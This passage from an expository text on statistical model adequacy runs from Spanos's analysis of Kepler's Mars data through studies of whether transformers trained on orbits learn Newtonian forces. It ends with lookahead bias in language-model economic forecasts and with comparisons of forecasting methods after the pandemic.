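$$\frac{1}{r} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 \cos\vartheta$$

Here *r* is the planet's distance from the Sun and ϑ is its angle from the long axis of the ellipse. From Kepler's 28 figures for Mars, Spanos estimates α₀ at 0.662062 and α₁ at 0.061333, with an R-squared of 0.999. Tests for non-normal errors, curvature, unequal variance and correlation between successive errors gave p-values from 0.11 to 0.78, so none rejected the model.

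R-squared alone could not have shown that the orbit is an ellipse. If Mars instead followed a circle centred slightly to one side of the Sun, with the same nearest and farthest distances, the straight line would still have an R-squared of about 0.9995 for observations spread evenly around the orbit. But the residuals would be positive at both ends of the range and negative in between, like those of the umbrella line.

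*Curve Fitting, the Reliability of Inductive Inference, and the Error-Statistical Approach* (Spanos, 2007) also estimates Ptolemy's model. The residuals were strongly correlated over time, and their behavior changed over the sample. Small errors can easily have such patterns. *Akaike-type criteria and the reliability of inference* (Spanos, 2010) cites a theorem that the errors of the best-fitting polynomial of degree 10 need to alternate in sign only 12 times, whereas 100 independent errors would change sign about 50 times.

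The evidence for Kepler is weaker than it looks, because the fit is too good. The typical residual is about 0.002% of the average value of 1/*r*. Astronomers of Kepler's time, working with the naked eye, measured angles to about a sixtieth of a degree at best, which implies errors in distance of roughly 0.03% or more. The 28 figures can therefore hardly be independent measurements. Kepler probably calculated or smoothed them using a theory, and if that theory was the ellipse, we should expect an ellipse to leave no pattern in the residuals.

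Gingerich's *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* reports that both Ptolemy's and Copernicus's predictions for Mars were wrong by nearly five degrees, about ten times the width of the full Moon, for a few weeks every 32 years. Copernicus had moved the Sun to the centre, but that change alone did not remove the error. A ten-year holdout sample would miss those weeks about two times in three.

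### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Spanos (2011), in *Foundational Issues in Statistical Modeling*, says that good fit and good prediction are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for statistical adequacy. They are not necessary because some processes are mostly chance. A model that treats the tosses of a fair coin as independent is statistically adequate, although its predictions are right only half the time.

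Spanos shows that a regression can fit the data closely and still be misspecified. In his example, an undisclosed variable explains 99.5% of the variation in the American population from 1955 to 1989, but the regression fails the tests of its assumptions. When Akaike's criterion is applied to five polynomials in that variable, it selects the fourth-degree one, although all five are misspecified. A model with a time trend and two earlier values of each variable passes these tests.

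The example is somewhat unfair to Akaike's criterion, which would have ranked the adequate model well above the chosen polynomial if both had been candidates. On the scale Spanos uses, where lower is better, the adequate model scores −101.7 and the polynomial scores 33.8. The weakness of the criterion, and of cross-validation, is that it only ranks the candidates, so it can't show when all of them are bad. In *Statistical modeling and inference in the era of Data Science*, Spanos (2021) accepts that splitting data into training, validation and test sets can improve predictions, but denies that it makes conclusions drawn from the model reliable.

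Spanos also thinks adequacy matters for prediction. An adequate model's forecast errors will have no pattern as long as the process generating the data stays the same, while an inadequate model will probably predict too high or too low for long stretches. His view conflicts with that of the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, who treat predictive accuracy as evidence that a model balances fit and simplicity well.

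People who are content with useful but false models can reasonably reply that a false model can predict well for reasons that a better theory explains. *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?* (Díez, Recio and Carman, 2022) uses Kepler's astronomy to explain Ptolemy's successful predictions of Mars. One reason for his success is that the orbit is nearly an off-centre circle. Spanos's estimates imply an ellipse only 0.4% narrower than it is long, so someone can use the circle to find Mars in the sky most of the time.

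Adequacy also depends on how precise the data are. Jupiter pulls Mars slightly off its ellipse, and modern measurements are precise enough to show this. Kepler's model would fail Spanos's tests on those data, but it would still be useful. A scientist can use the patterns in the residuals to decide where to look for a better theory, while a forecaster can often ignore them.

Even if the ellipse were statistically adequate, it would not explain the motion. Spanos separates statistical adequacy from substantive adequacy, which concerns causes and omitted variables. The equation for 1/*r* contains neither force nor mass, so it cannot predict what would happen if either changed.

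### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network trained only to predict orbits would go beyond Kepler's laws to Newton's. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, so that predicting the next position became much like predicting the next word in a sentence. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on this data.

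By the usual standard of machine learning, the transformer's results on solar systems left out of training were excellent. Its R-squared was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from predicting no change at one step ahead, and about 1/1,000 at 100 steps ahead.

The researchers tested how the transformer adapted to new tasks to find out what it had learned. Many rules fit any small dataset, and a method's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of them rather than others. If the transformer had learned something like Newtonian mechanics, it should tend to learn rules that depend on the planets' positions, velocities and masses.

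Their test, the inductive bias probe, is easiest to follow in a simpler experiment from the same paper. A walker starts on the first of five squares in a row and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. The network receives only the list of moves, so "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" look different to it although both end on the second square. After training it to predict the next move, the researchers did the following:

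1. They gave each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They took 100 lists of moves, each with the label of its final square, and trained a copy of the network a little further to predict the labels.
3. They had this copy predict labels for new lists.
4. They repeated this with new random labels until they had 100 copies.
5. They checked how often lists that end on the same square got the same prediction, and how often lists that end on different squares got different ones.

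The probe measures consistency instead of accuracy, because the examples may not determine the correct label of a square. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart. Yet the next move to which it assigned the highest probability was always legal.

For planets, the labels were random weighted sums of the numbers that describe the system's physical state. The researchers compared the transformer's predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the state directly. When the oracle's predictions for two orbits are close, the transformer's should be too. But the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions often differed when the states were very similar.

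Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn what they need to predict the next step. A network adapted to reconstruct the board from the list of moves often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right, which is all that predicting the next move requires. The earlier training was still useful. A transformer adapted to say which colour had more pieces was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

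### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also adapted the orbit transformer to predict the force on each planet. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that matches a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Newton's formula is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². In five samples of solar systems the search found five different formulas, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)), \qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right), \qquad F \propto \cos\!\left(\cos\!\left(e^{m_2}\right)\right)$$

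From the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

These formulas are better evidence that the transformer had no stable law of force than that it had five strange ones, because a search returns a formula even when the predictions follow none. For instance, if *m*₁ is the planet's mass, the first formula is nearly constant, because every planet in the simulations was much less massive than its star.

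The failure is also partly an identification problem. Doubling a planet's mass doubles both the force on it and the force needed to bend its path, so its orbit stays the same. The recorded positions therefore contained almost no information about the planets' masses, while the oracle received the masses directly.

Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways. The data they used to adapt the network included two true forces from every test orbit. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal how the masses compare. This time the formula was *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which at least weakens with distance but is still wrong. So the missing masses probably don't explain the whole result.

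(The paper includes a small test of three language models from 2025, all since superseded. Given a planet's positions and ten forces, without being told that they were forces, the models mostly predicted the rest poorly.)

The training data create a second identification problem. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and Kepler's laws and Newton's law make the same predictions for such orbits. Even a perfect prediction score on any number of solar systems simulated this way could not have shown which of the two a network was using.

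### A network that fits ellipses and a network that computes forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked to the design of the network and its inputs for the cause of the failure. They simplified the task to one planet orbiting a fixed sun and made three changes.

The first change was to replace the bins with ordinary numbers. A transformer initially represents each bin by a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn their order during training. Liu and colleagues found that the network released by Vafa's team had learned it only partly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from its bin's representation had an R-squared of 0.86. Without accurate positions, it is hard to calculate a distance, let alone its square. Using fewer bins also helped. In small experiments with one-dimensional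 waves, a network with ten times as many bins needed about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map of positions.

With ordinary numbers, small errors also grow when a network predicts many steps ahead from its own predictions, and the simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew away. So the second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, which trained the network to handle imperfect inputs. Vafa and colleagues had also tried ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better. With a suitable amount of noise, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary numbers worked better at every dataset size they tried.

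These two changes improved the predictions but did not produce Newton's law. The third change limited how many past positions the network could use. Liu and colleagues then tested how accurately a linear formula could recover various quantities from the network's internal activity. The table gives the R-squared of the best fit.

| Quantity | Two past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
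| Force on the planet | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it when it has 100 positions, as Kepler might have done, but it seems to calculate the force when it has only two.

Newton's law of motion explains why two positions favour force. Over a short interval Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

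$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_t)$$

The first two terms continue the latest movement in a straight line. The last term is the acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass, which bends the path towards the sun. In a circular orbit of radius 1, with the sun's pull also equal to 1 at that distance and Δ*t* = 0.2, as in the simulations, a planet now at (1, 0) was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago. The straight line leads to (1.020, 0.199), and the pull moves this by 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

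In principle, two positions and the time between them are also enough to work out the ellipse, but the calculation is much harder. The short context therefore makes the force-based solution easier but doesn't rule out the ellipse-based one.

### The objective or the design?

Liu and colleagues showed that a network trained to predict the next position can still represent forces. In that sense, the earlier failure came from design choices. But Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. Vafa and colleagues mention a similar earlier success, in which a network recovered the law of gravity after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

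A researcher who did not know the answer would probably have chosen the network with 100 positions, because it predicted more accurately. This is expected with noisy data. If each position has an independent error with variance σ², the straight-line term 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ has an error variance of 5σ², whereas an ellipse fitted to 100 points averages most of the noise away. Cross-validation would have favoured Kepler over Newton, which would have been the right choice for predicting more orbits of the same kind. So the predictive objective is partly to blame, because it did not favour a model based on forces.

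The two papers also measured different things. Liu and colleagues showed that forces are present in the network's internal activity, but a quantity can be present there without affecting the network's output. Unlike Vafa and colleagues, they did not adapt their network to new tasks, so it is unclear whether it would have passed the inductive bias probe. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a linear reading also finds only what the researcher already knows to look for.

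### New orbits and new conditions

The holdout samples in both papers contained new orbits of the same kind as the training orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would do better than an ellipse-fitting one in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. Nobody has measured the transfer error, in the sense used for gambles.

Whether they are right probably depends on what changes. Suppose a collision suddenly alters the planet's speed. The sun pulls as before, so a network that uses two positions should predict well again once both were recorded after the collision. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would rely mostly on outdated ones for a long time. The two-position formula starts by adding the latest change to the latest position, much as the robust devices did for British output in 2008, and recovers quickly for the same reason.

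Suppose the sun lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit would then be moving just fast enough to escape. The ellipse-fitting network would predict another orbit. The force-based network would also be wrong, because it would keep applying the old gravitational pull, and its first prediction would be 0.02 too close to the sun. A physicist who knew the new mass could use Newton's law to predict the escape before seeing any new positions.

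Liu and colleagues' network could not have learned to do that, because they gave the Sun the same mass in every simulation. Vafa and colleagues had varied the star's mass from half to five times that of the Sun. If the mass varies, a context of two positions would not be enough even for ordinary prediction, because two positions show how fast a planet is moving but a third is needed to show how strongly its star is pulling on it.

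## Language models as economic forecasters: when the test data have already been seen

The researchers who trained a network on planetary orbits had simulated all the solar systems and held some back, so they knew which ones it had not been trained on. Economists seldom know what was left out of the training data of a large language model, a network that learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the internet. In 2024 Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici had such models forecast American inflation at past dates, and the forecasts were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters and the Federal Reserve's staff. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) objects that such studies test the models on years their training text probably covers.

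### A forecast for 2022 with the answer in the training text

Suppose an economist takes a language model trained on text up to 2025, tells it that today is 15 May 2021 and that inflation is 4.2%, and asks for inflation a year later. With a regression, she could run a proper backtest by estimating the coefficients on data up to May 2021. She can't do that with a finished language model, because text from 2022 to 2025 has already shaped its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes.

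That text includes the answer, 8.3%. It also includes years of commentary attributing the surge to supply shortages, government spending and the war in Ukraine, so a model can produce a high forecast from a later explanation without reproducing the figure itself. Revised statistics can leak too, since agencies keep correcting their first estimates of GDP for years. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, cite a finding that language models asked for past GDP growth return a mixture of earlier and later figures.

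A leak can be hard to see in any single forecast. Suppose inflation turns out to be about 8.3%. The model would have forecast 3% without the later text, but that text moves its forecast 30% of the way to the outcome. The resulting forecast of 4.6% is one a sensible economist could have made, but the squared error has fallen from 28 to 14. In general, if the later text closes a share *w* of the gap between forecast and outcome, the squared error in the backtest is (1 − *w*)² times what it would be without the leak. When the same model forecasts next year's inflation, *w* is zero, so its error is no longer reduced.

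### Changing the date in the prompt

Eliseev and Seleznev, of the Bank of Russia, look for such leaks by changing the date in the prompt. Each prompt gives the Federal Reserve's interest rate, the latest inflation rate and the latest GDP growth, and asks the model to forecast one of the three a year ahead. Apart from those figures, the model is told to use no knowledge from after a cutoff date. A second version of each prompt keeps the figures and the cutoff but changes today's date to 2030.

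| | Use no knowledge from after | "Today" in the first prompt | "Today" in the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test I | 15 May 2002 | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |
| Test II | 15 May 2005 | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |

In Test I, a model that used no knowledge from after the cutoff would have the same information for both prompts: three figures and what it had learned about economies in general up to 2002. Its forecasts for the two prompts should therefore have the same distribution. If they differ, the likely cause is that the model used later knowledge, which is called lookahead bias.

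Test II lets the model use everything it has learned up to May 2005, including speeches by central bankers and news about house prices. The model will have no such background when it forecasts from a date after its release, so its past accuracy may be a poor guide to its future accuracy even if it uses no information from after the forecast date. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias. Test II can isolate this bias only if the model has passed Test I.

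They tested three openly available models from 2025, all since superseded: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. For each of 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025, they collected 100 answers to each of two prompts. They then shuffled the 200 answers into two random groups 10,000 times and counted how often the groups differed at least as much as the original ones. Because testing 80 dates makes a small p-value more likely to arise by chance, they multiplied the smallest p-value by 80. Every model failed both tests for all three variables. In Test I the corrected p-value was never above 0.008, the lowest that 10,000 shuffles allow.

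The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008 (an interest rate of 1%, growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%), all three models gave lower forecasts for every variable when the prompt gave the real date than when it said 2030. Most of the explanations given with the real date described the start of a recession, while those given with 2030 focused more on the risk of inflation.

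This does not show that the models used knowledge from after November 2008. Kimi-K2's explanations often mentioned events between the 2005 cutoff and the forecast date, such as stress in the financial system, which any economist of the time would have known about. Eliseev and Seleznev read a sample of answers from Test I and found few direct references to anything later. In Test II they found a clear case: Qwen3, forecasting from August 2008, cited the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. It predicted inflation of 2.1% for July 2009, but the actual figure was about −2%, so using later information doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

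A model's forecasts might also depend on the date itself. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts for different future dates up to 2035, for which there are no data to leak. Some forecasts differed, and Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season, but these differences were mostly smaller than those between forecasts for real and fake dates. Sensitivity to dates therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result.

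The tests don't measure how much a leak improves a model's apparent accuracy, and a model can fail because of a large difference on one date out of 80. But the largest differences came in the crisis and the pandemic, and those few quarters usually account for most of the mean squared error in a macroeconomic backtest.

### Why telling a model to forget does not work

Researchers often instruct the model to ignore information from after the forecast date, as Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici did. But during training, text from all dates adjusts the same weights, and an instruction in the prompt does not undo those adjustments.

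Reading the model's explanation is not a reliable way to check for memorization either. DeepSeek-V3.1 justified its pessimistic forecasts for November 2008 partly by the low interest rate, which sounds like a fair inference from the figures. The same low rate did not lead it to the same conclusion for 2030, and only this comparison gave reason to suspect that it was drawing on what it remembered about 2008.

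Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, also tested instructions to ignore later information. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in Congress, and it completed 344 of them exactly. When they told it to consider nothing from after the bill's introduction, it still completed 330 exactly. For 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, the number of exact completions rose from 60 to 73 when they added a date restriction.

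This is good evidence that the texts were in the training data, although a few completions may be lucky guesses, since bills use many stock phrases. It is weaker evidence that the instruction failed, because a bill's description is public on the day the bill is introduced, and a model can reproduce it without breaking the rule. Ludwig and colleagues cite a clearer example of looking ahead from Sarkar and Vafa. When the model Llama 2 was asked to predict risks from company calls held in September to November 2019, it mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

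Ludwig and colleagues report that GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time and the Senate 92.5% of the time, and they attribute this accuracy to leakage. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so a forecast that every bill fails would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time. GPT-4o did slightly worse than that, so leakage isn't needed to explain its accuracy.

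Some researchers hide names and dates from the model instead. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that this reduces leakage but can damage the meaning of the text. Hiding them also helps little in forecasting inflation, because an interest rate of 1%, growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7% may be enough for the model to guess that the period is late 2008.

Leakage is not always large. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) predicted next-day stock returns from financial news using models that had seen only earlier text. Their trading results were comparable to those of the best unrestricted models, even though those models had better language skills and may have benefited from leakage. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) finds that transcript-based forecasts of companies' investment still had some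 predictive value after the training cutoff (*t* = 3.44). The part linked to memorised outcomes was no longer significant, but the measure of memorisation barely varied after the cutoff, so the test had little chance of detecting an effect. Perhaps leakage matters less for daily stock returns because few people write about one company's share price on a given day, while thousands of articles discuss American inflation in 2022.

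### What a clean test costs

One remedy is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a model whose training text stops in 1999, which leaves more than two decades for testing. A model trained this way is weaker, and researchers have to filter the text and repeat the training for every cutoff.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, say that restricting training data by date causes "very little" loss of quality if the model is large enough. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and saved a version for each year from 2013 to 2024, trained only on data available by the end of that year. Portfolios based on these models' representations of news performed nearly as well as portfolios based on unrestricted models. The loss of general ability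 looks considerable, however. On seven tests of common sense and language, their largest model averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted model of the same size, and 58.5% for Gemma-3-1B, which has a quarter of the parameters.

Even a perfect test of a small date-limited model would show only how that model forecasts. An economist who wants to use a leading commercial model, which is far larger, still has to test the commercial model itself.

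A researcher can test a language model's forecasts on events after its release. Eliseev and Seleznev prefer the release date to the developer's stated training cutoff because they consider the cutoff unreliable. This removes lookahead bias, but the test period is short. With the numbers from Diebold's inflation example (an average difference in squared error of 0.12, with a standard deviation of 1), a researcher needs (1.96/0.12)², or about 267, monthly forecasts to expect a significant result. Collecting them takes 22 years, whereas a leading ranking of language models rarely had a model more than two months old in its top ten when Eliseev and Seleznev wrote.

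Testing after the event also leaves the economist free to try twenty prompts and report only the one that worked best. She can prevent this by registering her forecasts before the outcome is known. LiveMacroEval, the system described in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, collects a model's estimate of each economic indicator strictly before the official release. A live test can also let the model search the web with less context bias, because pages written after the outcome don't exist yet. Results on many indicators accumulate fairly quickly, but estimating a figure shortly before its publication is easier than forecasting it a year ahead. A year-ahead forecast still takes a year to check, and the model may change in the meantime. Ludwig and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o's results for identical prompts varied from month to month, with no announced change to the model.

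### Conditions for prediction and for estimation

Ludwig and colleagues set one condition for using a language model to predict, which they call no training leakage. A simplified version shows what it requires. Let *s* be the share of the test texts that were in the training data, and *p* the share in the population the researcher wants to predict. If the model's error rate is *e*₁ on texts it has seen and *e*₀ on new ones, then

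$$\text{measured error} - \text{true error} = (s-p)(e_1-e_0)$$

Suppose the model has seen 80% of the test texts and is wrong on 5% of those and 25% of the others. Its measured error is 9%, but its error on documents written after its training would be 25%, because it can't have seen any of them.

The condition holds if the shares *s* and *p* are equal. For future documents, the safest way to ensure this is to use a model with published weights and test it only on texts written after their release, which makes both shares zero. Testing on confidential records that never left an office also works. Ludwig and colleagues advise against testing closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, because outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

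They also allow a random sample from a fixed collection, such as all economics papers from 2000 to 2020, because the sample will contain seen and unseen papers in the same proportions as the collection. This is correct, but the 9% in the example would then be the right error rate for that collection and could not be used to estimate the error rate on next year's papers.

Economists also use language models to measure things, for example to label thousands of bills by topic and then relate topic to the sponsor's party. A model can label almost every bill correctly and still misstate that relationship. Suppose each party sponsors half of the bills, and 14% of Democrats' bills and 10% of Republicans' bills are about health. A model labels every bill correctly except for 3% of the Democrats' bills, which it wrongly marks as health bills. Its labels are 98.5% accurate, but they show a gap between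 the parties of 7 percentage points instead of 4.

The coefficient from the labels equals the true coefficient plus λ, the coefficient from a regression of the labelling errors on the sponsor's party. The remedy is a validation sample, a random set of bills that people read and label themselves. It provides an estimate of λ, which the researcher subtracts:

$$b_{\text{corrected}} = b_{\text{labels}} - \hat\lambda$$

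In this example, people read 250 of the 5,000 bills, and the corrected gap has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Using only those 250 bills would give a standard error of 4.1 points, so the flawed labels are still useful.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the method on real bills with the same sample sizes. The corrected estimates were nearly unbiased and more accurate than estimates from the validation sample alone. Without a correction, the choice of model and prompt could change the size of a coefficient and even its sign. They apply the same rule to language models that stand in for human subjects. The models' responses can add to a sample of real people but not replace it.

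### Before and after the pandemic

Most forecasting models do not learn from internet text, so a backtest can properly restrict them to data available at the time of each forecast. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) compares such models with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economists' forecasts every quarter. It also includes TabPFN, a network of the same general type as a language model, which can't have memorised American inflation because it was trained entirely on made-up tables of numbers.

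Goulet Coulombe estimated the statistical models on data starting in 1961 and re-estimated them every two years. The table gives root mean squared errors for forecasts one quarter ahead, divided by the error of an autoregression. "Before" covers 2007 to 2019. "After" covers 2022 to early 2025 for GDP growth and unemployment, and 2021 to early 2025 for inflation.

| Method | GDP, before | GDP, after | Unemployment, before | Unemployment, after | Inflation, before | Inflation, after |
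|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression with common factors | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.89 | 1.94 | 1.19 | 1.43 |
| Ridge regression | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.44 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.84 | 1.11 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.86 | 1.43 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| Boosted trees with linear corrections | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 1.14 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
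| TabPFN | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Professional forecasters | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 0.86 | 1.59 |

Before the pandemic, 16 of these 24 entries beat the autoregression, but only three did afterwards. Forecasts of GDP growth a year ahead are an exception. Nearly every method beat the benchmark on these after the pandemic, and TabPFN's error was about half the benchmark's.

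The methods' accuracy rankings from before the pandemic mostly did not hold afterwards. Across all the methods in the study, the correlation between a method's rank before and after is about 0.3 for GDP growth and for unemployment, 0.2 for inflation and 0.5 for housing starts. The most accurate method before the pandemic (or one tied for first) remained the most accurate afterwards in only two of the 12 cases, which cover four variables at three horizons.

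Goulet Coulombe mainly argues that users should care about reliability as well as average accuracy. The Sortino ratio, borrowed from finance, divides a method's average gain over the benchmark by the typical size of its shortfalls. Professional forecasters did well on it before the pandemic, and Goulet Coulombe concludes that they are hard to beat because they rarely fail badly. Their inflation forecasts after 2021 are a serious exception, with the largest error in the table's last column and the worst cumulative shortfall of any method. A method's past reliability also did not predict its later reliability. Kernel ridge regression's ratio fell from 2.85 to −0.43 for GDP growth, and the boosted trees' ratio fell from 7.73 to −0.59 for unemployment.

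The later periods contain only 13 to 17 quarters, and Goulet Coulombe treats their results as suggestive. The professionals' error for inflation was 59% larger, but even that difference is not statistically significant (*t* = −1.19), partly because their misses came in long runs.

A plausible explanation for those runs is that the autoregression forecast persistent high inflation because its data included the 1970s. The professionals probably expected a return to the usual rate, much as British models predicted one after the location shift of 2008. Consistent with this, *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) reports that its neural network was much more accurate than the professionals while inflation was rising in 2021 to 2023, but that the professionals anticipated the fall better. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because its designers already knew about the surge, while the professionals had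 to forecast it at the time.

More flexible models may not improve forecasts much. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, forecast the range of likely unemployment rates a month ahead with deep neural networks and a large set of economic indicators. Shrinking the coefficients was essential, but allowing for curved relationships improved the forecasts only slightly. Linear ridge regression was the most accurate method for next quarter's GDP growth after the pandemic, but among the worst for inflation.

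By December 2026, a language model released in December 2025 could be tested on only about four quarterly GDP figures published since its release. The methods in Goulet Coulombe's study were tested on 51 quarters before the pandemic, and their ranking over those quarters still predicted their ranking in the next period poorly.
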